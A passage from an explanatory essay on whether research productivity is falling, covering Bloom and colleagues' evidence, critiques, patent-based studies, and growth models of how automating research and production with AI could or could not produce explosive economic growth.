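| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 | 5 |
| US economy (TFP) | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 | – |

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year. Research on better seeds grew much faster, so yield growth per unit of research fell. But when research on crop protection is also counted, this measure rises for cotton, by 1.3 percent a year. The claim in the published abstract of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look" is therefore slightly too strong.

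For disease research, Bloom and colleagues measure output as years of life saved. They multiply the share of deaths the disease causes, the years of life lost per death and the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. For example, if a disease causes 20 percent of deaths, ten years of life are lost per death and the death rate falls by 5 percent, the gain is 0.2 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.1 years per person, or 100 years per 1,000 people. For cancer, the gain was slightly more than 100 years per 1,000 people around 1990, but only about 60 in the 2000s. For each published clinical trial on cancer, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006.

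This measure is rougher than the one for chips. Spending by disease is hard to find, so the number of publications is used as a proxy for research effort. If scientists now split the same work into more papers, part of the measured fall in productivity comes from publishing habits. The cancer figures also show productivity rising until the mid-1980s before it fell, whereas steady depletion of ideas would produce a decline throughout.

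Bloom and colleagues also looked at publicly traded companies. Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the sample, at an average rate of about 10 percent a year. They trust these data less than the case studies, but a database of companies is less likely to be a misleading sample than a handful of chosen technologies.

For the whole US economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares growth in total factor productivity (TFP) with investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books and films. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, mostly because research effort rose 23-fold. Slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. The decline averages 5.1 percent a year, and at that rate the United States has to double its research effort every 13 or 14 years to keep growth constant.

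The case studies and the national figures each address a weakness in the other. National research productivity could appear to fall because a growing economy spreads its researchers over more products, even if the number per product stays the same. But in the case studies, research effort on each product rose enormously. The case studies could mislead if progress slows within every product while new ones keep appearing, as semiconductors followed vacuum tubes. The national figures should include growth from new products, and they also show falling research productivity.

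### Percentages or absolute gains

DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, accepted that ideas were getting harder to find when progress is measured in proportional terms, but questioned why that should be the benchmark. The choice of benchmark can reverse the result. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, calculate that the number of transistors on a chip was rising about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Given an 18-fold rise in researchers, research productivity increased by a factor of about 64,000 if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell by a factor of 18 if each idea adds a fixed percentage.

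Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues measure progress differently in different cases. Bloom and colleagues measure life expectancy in absolute years because it has risen along a fairly straight line, but they use percentages for crop yields and US TFP, even though yields have also risen along a straight line, as has TFP since 1950. The critics conclude that choosing a measure to match the historical trend guarantees a steady output of ideas, so any increase in the number of researchers must appear as a fall in research productivity.

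This is true of Moore's Law, where Bloom and colleagues assume a constant growth rate, but less true of the crops. Research on corn and soybeans rose by nearly the same factor, but research productivity fell by a factor of 52 for corn and 19 for soybeans because their yields grew differently.

In a reply printed as an appendix to Guzey and colleagues' paper, Bloom and colleagues say that ideas have no natural unit, so they focus on exponential growth, which has raised living standards for more than a century. They add that linear growth supports their case, because if it takes exponentially growing research to add a constant amount each year, constant percentage growth must be even harder to sustain.

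The reply is convincing on the economic question, because GDP forecasts are about percentage growth, and a constant number of researchers has not produced constant percentage growth. But the title "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" suggests a broader claim. The working paper acknowledges that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be more accurate, and the evidence for that narrower claim is much stronger than the evidence that scientists are running out of things to discover.

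### Which research counts

The 18-fold increase for chips includes everything the main firms spent on research. By 2010 only 8 percent of Intel's patents were in semiconductors, so Bloom and colleagues also weight each firm's spending by the share of its patents in that field, which cuts the increase to 8-fold. A broader count gives a 26-fold increase. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold increase, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

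Guzey and colleagues show how further assumptions could erase the increase in research needed to double chip density. They start from an eightfold increase and suppose that half of today's semiconductor research is about solar cells, sensors and other things unrelated to chip density, which lowers the figure to 4. They then suppose that the average talent of researchers has fallen as the best people leave for software, which lowers it to 1. Finally, they suppose that ageing companies have made it twice as hard to get an idea into production, which lowers it to 0.5 and would mean that chip ideas have become easier to find. They don't believe this result, and say it is extremely unlikely that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant. The exercise shows that the size of the decline in research productivity is uncertain, but three of its four steps are guesses that all push in the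 same direction.

The dispute over talent is more serious. Dividing spending by a wage is supposed to adjust for talent, because less able researchers earn less and so count for less. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay doesn't follow ability closely enough. In 1976, the year he co-founded Apple, Steve Wozniak earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, only 1.22 times the average for male graduates. If an industry loses researchers like him, its measured effort hardly changes, but its output of ideas might fall a lot.

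### Researchers who duplicate one another's work

Doubling the number of researchers may not double the number of discoveries, because some teams will pursue the same ones. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and represent it by raising the number of researchers to a power, λ, below one. With λ at 3/4, an 18-fold rise in chip researchers counts as only an 8.7-fold rise (18^0.75), so research productivity in chips falls by a factor of 8.7. With λ at 1/2, it falls by a factor of 4.2.

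Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 for their main results, partly because economists don't agree on the right value. The decline in the chip industry would remain at any value above zero, but λ affects what a sudden increase in researchers could achieve. Depletion depends on how much researchers have already found, while duplication depends on how many are searching at once. If duplication is strong, a million extra researchers arriving in one year would discover less than they would if the same amount of work were spread over decades.

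### TFP as a measure of ideas

Guzey and colleagues reject the national result altogether, because they don't think TFP measures innovation. US TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 percent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, but it's implausible that Italian technology was worse.

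These examples are good evidence against using a decade of TFP data to measure technology. They are weaker evidence that American research productivity has stayed constant since the 1930s, because that would require the true rate of technological progress to have risen 23-fold, along with research effort. Even if the rate started at only 1 percent a year, it would now be 23 percent.

Another weakness of TFP is that an idea has to reach the market before it can raise output. The magazine Asterisk gives the example of better seeds that farmers don't buy, perhaps because trying a new variety is risky. Yields would stagnate and research productivity would appear to fall, even though plant breeders were as inventive as ever. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, a post on a forum about progress, compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel without accelerating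 faster. The engine may be losing efficiency, but the car may also be going uphill. The post argues that Bloom and colleagues attribute the whole gap between effort and growth to diminishing returns, represented by the parameter β, when many combinations of causes would fit their data equally well.

There is some direct evidence that discovery has become harder. Bloom and colleagues cite 2009 work by Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones), who found that inventors were getting their first patent at an older age and working in larger teams. He argues that researchers have more to learn before they can add anything new, which would slow research even if plenty of good ideas remained.

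### Counting patents instead of growth

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) test separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. They measure ideas by patents, which they link to Census Bureau records for nearly all private US employers outside farming. The panel runs from 1977 to 2021, but the patent counts stop at 2016 because some applications take years to be granted.

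Patents vary enormously in importance, so they use two further measures. One is the number of citations a patent receives from other firms in its first five years. The other counts "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. They measure research by R&D spending and by three payroll measures, which include companies that the government's R&D surveys miss.

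Inflation-adjusted research spending rose by a factor of 2.9, and patents per dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Citations and breakthroughs per dollar also ended higher, although breakthroughs surged with the personal computer and the internet and then fell back. These results adjust spending for inflation rather than wages, but that doesn't explain why they differ from those of Bloom and colleagues. Skilled wages generally rise faster than prices, so dividing spending by wages would show a larger increase in patents per researcher than in patents per dollar.

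The choice of companies matters more. Among publicly traded firms alone, the group Bloom and colleagues used for their company-level results, patents per dollar fell. But these firms' share of American patents has dropped from 63 to 55 percent.

Fort and colleagues also estimate how a firm's patents change with its research spending. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 percent more on research later obtained about 2.5 percent more patents. By 2012–16, the figure was 4.6 percent. The response is still less than proportional, but an extra dollar of research does not seem to have become less effective. These are correlations, and a firm with a promising new technology may both spend more and patent more, but that could explain the trend only if the effect had grown over time.

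Their third test is whether the average firm patents less than before, after accounting for changes in its research effort. They find a clear long-run decline in only two of the test's 18 versions. But one of those two compares patent grants with R&D spending, which comes closest to the question Bloom and colleagues asked. In that version, patenting rose much more slowly than expected from research budgets.

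### Where the growth went

Patents also continue to predict growth. In 1977–82, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. In 2012–17, the difference was 3.7 points. Fort and colleagues divide the total sales growth of patenting firms into a part predicted by their patents, a part predicted by changes in employment, and everything else. The figures are in percentage points over five years, and some don't sum exactly because of rounding.

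| Period | Total sales growth | Predicted by patents | Predicted by employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–87 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–92 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–97 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–07 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–12 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–17 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Patents predict between 1 and 4 points of growth in every period, and 27 percent of total growth over 40 years. Growth, rather than ideas, has become harder to find in the sense that the part of growth unrelated to a firm's own patents or employment was positive for 25 years but turned negative after 2007.

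The decline depends partly on the starting point, since "everything else" was at its lowest in 1977–82. Its peak in 1987–92 is also partly an artefact, because the census of finance and insurance first entered the data in 1992. The drop after 2007 has neither problem, but it coincides with the financial crisis.

"Everything else" also includes the benefits a firm gets from other firms' ideas. Fort and colleagues suggest these benefits may have shrunk, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals away from their inventions. Or new ideas may be narrower than they used to be and less useful to anyone but their owners. That would be a form of ideas getting harder to find, and it would show up in the last column of the table rather than the patents column.

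### Whether a patent is a constant unit

How far these results contradict Bloom and colleagues depends on what a patent represents. Suppose 100 researchers produce 100 patents a year. If the economy already has 1,000 patents, the stock of patents grows by 10 percent. Once it has 10,000, another 100 patents increase the stock by only 1 percent. Growth per researcher has fallen by nine-tenths, even though each researcher still produces as many patents as before.

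If each patent adds a fixed amount to technology, steady patenting per researcher is compatible with diminishing returns. In the equation Fort and colleagues use, patents per researcher fall only if β is above 1. With β between 0 and 1, each researcher produces more patents as knowledge accumulates, but the growth rate per researcher still declines. If each patent instead raises technology by a fixed percentage, which is how Bloom and colleagues define an idea, rising patents per researcher would contradict their conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find.

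Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents need not mean a higher growth rate of patents. They report that the growth rate of the total US patent stock rose over the period, with large swings. That counts against a steady decline in the growth of ideas, but constant research productivity would require the growth rate to have nearly tripled, as research effort did.

The content of patents has also changed. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s, as firms in information, management and professional services took their place. Nobody knows how many software patents equal one machine tool patent. Companies keep some inventions secret and take out some patents mainly to block competitors.

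The breakthrough measure only partly helps with this. It subtracts the average for each year from patents' scores, so it would not detect a fall in novelty shared by all patents. Asterisk reports that an earlier version of the study found a fall in the stock-market value of the average patent, and interprets this as a sign that markets reward good technology less than they did. The fall could also mean that the technology became less valuable.

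The stronger link between patents and sales is better evidence that patents haven't become trivial, but it isn't conclusive, because patents may help a company take customers from its rivals without making the economy more productive. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found evidence of something similar without relying on patent counts. Using census data on US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they found that R&D had become more effective at raising a firm's TFP. They also inferred that the results of R&D were becoming obsolete faster and that technological rivalry had risen sharply. Each company could then earn a high return on research even while much of that research went into overtaking competitors who had just overtaken the company.

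Lashkari and Pearce (2026) propose another way to separate the explanations. If ideas are getting harder to find, productivity growth should slow across all industries, perhaps roughly in proportion to how much research they do. The slowdown after 2004 only partly fits this prediction, because it was especially large in wholesale and retail trade, which do little research of their own. But wholesalers and retailers depend on technology that other industries invent, so their productivity growth could still slow if computer makers ran short of ideas.

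There is strong evidence that the research needed to sustain percentage growth has risen greatly, but not that depletion of ideas caused all of the rise. Fort and colleagues give good reasons to think that part of the problem arises after an invention is made.

### What this means for automated research

If ideas are getting scarcer, AI researchers will face the same difficulty as human ones. On the past trend, research effort must double every 13 or 14 years to keep growth steady, so a one-off doubling would cover only that period, and a tenfold rise would cover about 45 years. Each additional researcher helps less than the last, but the total effect could still be large if the increase arrived quickly and kept going. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that if low output per researcher is what limits growth, the right response is to add a vast number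 of researchers, such as the "country of geniuses" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects from AI.

If the problem is turning ideas into growth, many new inventions could go unused. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where Goldschlag works, suggests several possible obstacles. Good methods may spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, slower workforce growth has reduced the number of start-ups, and large incumbents use political connections to protect themselves. Automating laboratories would not remove any of these obstacles.

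Fort and colleagues found that patents predicted 2 points of sales growth over the five years to 2017. Doubling that contribution would have added roughly another 2 points, or 0.4 percent a year, before counting any benefit to other firms. Most of the gains from an important invention would normally come from those wider benefits, which Fort and colleagues suspect have weakened. AI could still raise growth without inventing anything, for example by making existing services cheaper to provide, and the size of that gain does not depend on whether ideas are scarce.

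## Working out what diminishing returns imply for long-run growth

To get from falling research productivity to a growth forecast, economists use an equation called the idea production function. The usual version is

dA/dt = θ × S^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, with TFP as a proxy, and dA/dt is how much A rises per unit of time. S is the number of effective researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

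Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth of A = θ × S^λ ÷ A^β

More researchers raise the growth rate, and every past advance lowers it. Growth holds steady only if the two effects cancel, so S^λ and A^β have to grow at the same rate. S^λ grows λ times as fast as the number of researchers, and A^β grows β times as fast as technology. In steady growth, therefore,

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of S = r × growth of S

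The ratio r is the returns to research, the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent.

For the US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu use an r of 0.32, which they take from Bloom and colleagues. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of research effort between 1930 and 2015 at 4.3 percent a year and rounds it to 4. Technology should then grow by 0.32 × 4 = 1.3 percent a year. That is close to the historical record, but the match doesn't test the theory, because r comes from the same history.

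The equation allows very fast growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also works through a case in which the number of effective researchers grows about fivefold a year for a decade, once AI systems do as much research as people. Technology becomes about 50 times better over that decade, an improvement that would normally take more than 300 years. Ideas get harder to find just as quickly, but the number of researchers grows faster.

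### A tenfold increase in researchers

Suppose instead that the number of researchers jumps tenfold once and then goes back to growing by 4 percent a year. Technology ends up 10^0.32 = 2.1 times as high as it would have been without the jump. If researchers don't duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), the growth rate of technology also jumps tenfold at first, then falls back to its earlier level.

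| Years after the jump | TFP growth (percent a year) | TFP compared with no jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Eventually | 1.3 | 2.1 |

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) derives a formula for how long growth takes to fall halfway back to its old rate. In this example, it takes only 2.4 years. With more duplication, the burst is smaller and lasts longer. If λ is one half and r is still 0.32, growth jumps to just 4 percent and takes 14 years to fall halfway back. So r determines how much technology eventually improves, but the speed depends on λ and β separately. This makes the speed hard to forecast because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, the national data show only the ratio of the two.

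If the number of researchers stops growing while problems keep getting harder, technology still improves, but ever more slowly. With λ again at 1, growth of 1.3 percent a year halves after 25 years and falls below 0.3 percent after a century.

### Romer's model and Jones's reply

In Romer's 1990 model, β is zero, so a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth. Charles Jones replied in 1995 that research effort had grown enormously without a matching rise in economic growth. He made β positive. In the resulting model of semi-endogenous growth, growth still comes from research but lasts only while the number of researchers keeps growing.

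Jones kept Romer's central insight that ideas, unlike objects, can be used by any number of people at once. A million workers need a million computers, but their spreadsheet software has to be written only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas rather than the number per person. A larger population can support more researchers, and everyone can use what they find.

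The table compares the two models, starting in each case from technology growth of 1.3 percent a year.

| What happens to the number of researchers | Romer (β = 0) | Semi-endogenous (r = 0.32, λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Growth stays at 1.3 percent | Growth fades towards zero |
| Grows by 4 percent a year | Growth keeps rising | Growth stays at 1.3 percent |
| Jumps tenfold, then stays constant | Growth is ten times higher forever | Growth jumps, then fades towards zero |
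| Shrinks by 1 percent a year | Technology never exceeds 3.6 times its current level | Technology never exceeds 1.7 times its current level |

The last row uses what Jones calls the "empty planet" result. If the population and the research workforce both shrink, living standards stop rising in both models. Fertility in high-income countries as a group is already below the level that keeps a population stable.

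A country can't escape this by spending a larger share of its income on research. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), which uses a semi-endogenous growth model, again finds that saving and research intensity mainly affect the level of output, while population growth drives long-run growth. Better education has the same limitation. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, 20 years of schooling makes them much more productive, but the next generation of researchers gets the same 20 years and is no more productive than the last.

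These level effects can still last for decades. Jones divides the roughly 2 percent annual growth in US output per person since the 1950s into its sources. Rising education contributed 0.5 percentage points, a larger share of people in work added 0.2, and better use of existing talent and resources added 0.3. The growing share of the workforce doing research added 0.7. Population growth, the only source that can continue indefinitely, added 0.3. The split is rough because Jones assumes an r of one third and then infers how fast the share of researchers grew.

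It implies that growth will eventually fall to about 0.3 percent a year unless something changes. There are already some signs of this. The number of researchers in the rich countries of the OECD grew by 4.1 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 but by only 2.8 percent a year from 2003 to 2018.

The world could find more human researchers. Fewer than 10 million of its more than 7 billion people work full time in research, and in 2016 women made up less than 12 percent of US inventors. Jones estimates that having three to seven times as many researchers would eventually raise incomes by 44 to 91 percent. If half of that gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. That would roughly double the long-run rate but fall far short of a sharp acceleration.

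### When output can buy researchers

If machines can do research, a growing economy can buy more researchers. Better technology raises output, the extra output pays for more machines, and those machines improve technology further.

Whether this loop speeds up depends on r. In the simplest case, output rises in proportion to technology and a fixed share of output pays for research. If r is 0.32, doubling research effort eventually raises technology by 25 percent. Output rises by the same amount and pays for 25 percent more research, which raises technology by a further 7 percent. The next round adds 2 percent. Each round adds less than the last, and technology ends up 39 percent higher, compared with 25 percent without the loop.

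With r at 1.2, the first doubling of research raises technology by a factor of 2.3. The extra output funds 2.3 times as much research, which raises technology by a factor of 2.7, and each round is larger than the one before. Growth becomes explosive once r exceeds 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses similar algebra for AI software that improves itself, with the number of chips held fixed. In that case, more efficient software has the same role as higher output, because it lets the same chips do the work of more researchers.

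For the whole economy, the estimate of r is 0.32, far below 1. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone would not sustain even steady exponential growth if the population were constant. If the population is growing and r is one third, automating research raises long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With population growth of 1 percent a year, economic growth would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

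The transition could be far more dramatic than that. They estimate that if AI software matched the human brain's ability and efficiency, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months. Research effort could therefore grow very quickly for a while even though the loop eventually weakens, much as in the tenfold example but with repeated jumps.

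### Automating production as well as research

Machines might take over the production of ordinary goods and services as well as research. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, analyse the two cases separately and find that they work very differently.

If machines do all the work in production, they can also build more machines, so an economy that reinvests enough of its output can grow quickly without new ideas. If technology also improves at a steady rate, this produces a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate keeps rising but output stays finite at any given time. Diminishing returns to research don't prevent this, because the extra output comes from more machines rather than faster discovery.

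Natural resources would slow this down. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which 5 percent of income goes to land and other fixed resources and the rest goes to machines. Its long-run growth rate is TFP growth divided by the share of income that doesn't go to machines or other capital. With TFP growth of 1.3 percent, output grows by 1.3 ÷ 0.05 = 26 percent a year. If a third of income goes to capital, as it does now, the same calculation gives 1.3 ÷ 0.67 = 1.9 percent. So automating production could raise growth to about 26 percent a year without any change in the pace of innovation.

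The two kinds of automation also reinforce each other. When technology improves, the economy can afford more machines for production too, so output eventually rises by more than technology does. If machines and other capital account for a share α of production, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1 ÷ (1 − α) percent. With research fully automated, growth is then explosive if

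r > 1 − α

At a capital share (α) of 0.4, r would have to exceed 0.6, so an r of 0.32 is too low. But the required r falls as machines take over more of production, and once α passes 0.68, an r of 0.32 is enough. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can become explosive even when people still do some of the work in both research and production. This requires an elasticity of substitution between tasks of at least one. They find that below one, the tasks left to people prevent explosive growth.

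### Whether machines would face the same returns

All these calculations use a value of r estimated from human researchers, and machines might do better. Trammell and Korinek cite Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that researchers' average ability has fallen as the field has drawn in more people. AI developers could avoid this by running many copies of their best model. Correcting for the fall in ability, Ekerdt and Wu estimate r at about 0.6, which would be roughly enough for explosive growth at today's capital share if machines did all the research. A single large AI system might also waste less effort than many people who have to read one another's papers.

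AI may also have a smaller effect, for several reasons. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing in a pond, where a better fisherman doesn't increase the number of fish. Similarly, an AI system might cope better than a person with the growing amount there is to learn before reaching the frontier, but this wouldn't increase the number of ideas left to find. Some experiments also have to happen one after another, and in the extreme case, adding researchers raises growth only up to a fixed ceiling. AI systems doing research may also need information that only the wider economy can generate, such as how a product performs in use, and they could run short of it quite soon.

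Companies' incentives could weaken the loop too. An invention earns profits only until a better one replaces it, so companies have little reason to pay for inventions that will be replaced almost at once. In one case modeled by Aghion and colleagues, growth slows because machines speed up the first stage of each invention while people still have to complete the second. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), knowledge also grows more slowly once automation passes a certain level, because researchers combine ideas that are closer together. These models show that more automation doesn't always lead to more innovation, but neither establishes how strong the effect would be in practice.

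A more basic objection is that S counts researchers as if enough weak ones could always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes this criticism of models based on Jones's. Making an AI system cheaper to run lets a company run more copies of it, but if the system can't design an experiment, more copies won't change that. The paper therefore bases its conditions for an explosion on how fast AI takes over research tasks.

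### The historical argument

Economies may have gone through a loop like this before. For most of history, better technology led to more people instead of higher living standards. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) describes how a small ancient population had few ideas, and each new one raised consumption briefly, until the population grew and used up the gain. But the larger population then had ideas more often. Eventually ideas arrived too fast for population growth to cancel out their gains, and living standards began to rise.

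The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993. People take the place of machines in the equations above, so the condition for explosive growth has the same form and requires r to exceed the share of income that goes to land. If r was also 0.32 then, growth would have accelerated wherever land earned less than 32 percent of income.

Davidson uses the same mechanism to explain why the acceleration stopped. Around 1880 the richest countries went through the demographic transition, after which people had fewer children as they became richer, so more output no longer produced more people. If AI systems could replace workers and researchers, extra output would once again produce extra labour. Davidson concludes that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible this century. The theory predicts explosive growth if machines can do the research, and stagnation if research depends on a human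 population that has nearly stopped growing.

The best-known statistical version comes from David Roodman, Davidson's colleague at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Roodman fitted a curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE, and this is the curve that reaches infinity by 2047. In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson instead added machine intelligence to a standard growth model, without using ancient data. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, expensive machines at first do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage, but eventually do most jobs. Growth in the model rises from 4.3 percent a year to around 40 percent, about the rate at which computers were improving.

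Roodman's date of 2047 deserves little weight, even if the population story is right. He extends a curve in which the feedback from output to growth never stops, but on Davidson's account it stopped around 1880. Extending the curve therefore makes sense only if something restores the feedback, and data from before 1880 can't show whether AI will do so. The early figures are also rough estimates, and researchers disagree about how well a smoothly accelerating curve fits them.

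Other curves also fit the data. Samuel Hammond, who wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's critique, considers much of this work little more than curve fitting. He prefers the economist Thomas Philippon's finding that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year, with rare jumps in that amount when a major technology spreads. Philippon finds only one such jump in the United States in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread. On this view, AI would bring another jump, after which the growth rate would slowly decline.

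Specialists have mostly expected slow growth. Davidson reports a survey in which every expert was at least 90 percent sure that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average to 2100. But the survey gave them growth data only for the twentieth century and did not mention AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would expect if machines could do most jobs.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's three drivers

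Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons to expect growth of 30 percent a year if AI can do most human work. The first is the loop between output and research. They argue that the threshold of 0.68, which comes from their review, is easy to meet. Copying every factory, machine and worker in an economy should double its output, and if AI lets investment supply the workers as well, α is close to 1.

The second driver is the number of digital workers, which can increase output without new technology. If the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate, the computing needed to match one worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that price, an economy that reinvested at least 20 percent of its income could increase output by 30 percent a year by adding digital workers and equipment.

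The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. At 10^16 operations a second, which is also within the range of published estimates, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to reinvest all its income. The calculation also leaves out robots, which digital workers would need to lay bricks or change a dressing. However, the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years.

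The third driver is the one-time rise in the level of output when machines take over most tasks within a few years. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, people keep a tenth of all tasks, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and output rises 100-fold. Output grows 58 percent a year if this takes 10 years, but only 6 percent a year if it takes 80. The example assumes that machines can supply unlimited amounts of whatever they automate. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this driver weaker than the other two.

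### Regulation, physical inputs and the pace of automation

They then rate each of nine objections as unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, which they define as 30 percent a year. Three of the more serious objections concern regulation, physical inputs and slow automation.

Governments could limit the training of large AI models or ban AI from particular jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to be evaded, as controls on nuclear weapons have been, because the economic and military rewards for breaking them would be large. They cite England, which from the 1780s tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers got them out anyway, and the government had abandoned the restrictions by the 1840s.

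This example shows only that a country has trouble keeping a technology from its rivals. The country might still be able to slow the technology's use at home. A worldwide ban on powerful AI might well fail, but a ban isn't needed to prevent a sharp acceleration in growth. Ordinary rules about who may prescribe drugs, sign off a building or represent a client could leave many tasks with people for decades. That delay alone might be enough, since an increase in output that takes growth of 30 percent a year to reach in ten years takes only about 7 percent a year to reach in forty.

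They calculate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that towns and cities cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. They infer that output could grow about 100-fold before energy or land ran out, even if the economy used them no more efficiently than now. At 30 percent growth a year, output would reach that level in 18 years, so these limits would allow a sharp acceleration but could end it within two decades.

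The speed of construction seems a more pressing limit than the total amount of sunlight. To sustain growth of 30 percent a year, the world would have to double its power stations, factories and mines about every two and a half years. The closest precedent Erdil and Besiroglu offer is China, which sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent at its peak. Hammond replies that China was catching up from a much lower base. It could copy equipment and methods that already existed elsewhere, whereas an economy at the frontier would have to develop new ones at the same time. Machines that build machines might make 30 percent growth possible, but China's record isn't evidence that they would.

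The third objection is that some tasks may be much harder to automate than others, which would spread the gains over a long period. If automation raised output 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is the slowest plausible transition, which would give average annual growth of 26 to 36 percent. They base this on forecasts of how much more computing it would take to automate the last tasks than the first ones. Those forecasts cover when AI systems could do the work, and companies may take much longer to use them.

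They add that automating the last tasks matters most. As long as people do some essential work, that work holds back everything else, so automating it produces a large gain at the end. This is convincing if automation eventually reaches every task, but if it stops at 95 percent, the largest part of the gain won't happen.

Erdil and Besiroglu's overall conclusion is ambiguous. In their introduction, they give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century. In their discussion, they give about the same odds of explosive growth if near-complete automation happens. These estimates are consistent only if they consider automation almost certain, and they leave the case for that to other work. Their arguments support only the second estimate.

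### Hammond's critique of the threshold

Hammond's main objection is to the threshold. He doubts that r would stay at 0.32 as the number of researchers grew, and expects it to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. He compares AI workers to migrant workers in Qatar, whose labour is worth little to employers because there are so many of them.

The comparison doesn't quite fit, because r measures what research adds to technology, not what an extra labourer adds to a building site. But the worry about extrapolation is reasonable. The estimate of 0.32 comes from a period when US research effort rose 23-fold over about 70 years. With the fivefold annual growth in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, research effort would rise by more than that in two years, and nobody has observed what happens to returns when effort grows that fast.

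Even so, a lower r would not by itself rule out explosive growth. If r fell to 0.1, the threshold for α would rise from 0.68 to 0.9. An economy in which machines did nearly all the work and natural resources earned 5 percent of income would still exceed that threshold. Growth would fail to become explosive only if r fell almost to zero or α stayed well below 1.

Hammond also argues that limited demand may keep α from getting so high. If a pizzeria keeps getting more productive, its customers eventually have all the pizza they want and spend their money on something else. GDP counts goods at their prices, and a good's price falls as it becomes abundant, so further increases in supply add less to measured growth. He also argues that an economy in which owners spend all their income on building more machines would end in a glut, like China's empty cities. This is less persuasive, since GDP includes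 investment and the machines could also make things people want. But if people increasingly spend their money on services they want other people to provide, the share of the economy that machines can expand may stop growing well before it reaches 0.9.

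## Calculating how much automation would make growth explosive

The return to research of 0.32 is an average for the whole economy, and returns differ widely between fields. Chips and software have improved much faster than most technology, and AI systems run on both. Davidson and colleagues therefore divide research into software research, chip research and general research, which covers everything else. Better software and chips let AI do more of the work in all three, and in producing ordinary goods and services. This raises output, part of which pays for more chips and research.

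In their model, growth becomes explosive if

fY + fS × rS + fH × rH + fA × rA ÷ (1 − α) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks automated in one part of the economy, and each r is the returns to research there. Y stands for output (ordinary production), S for software, H for hardware (chips) and A for general research. The labour share of income is 1 − α.

To see where the terms come from, suppose the AI workforce (all the work AI systems can do in a year) grows by 1 percent.

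- Machines do a share fS of software research, so research effort there rises by fS percent and software eventually gets fS × rS percent better. The same chips can then do that much more AI work.
- By the same reasoning, chips get fH × rH percent better.
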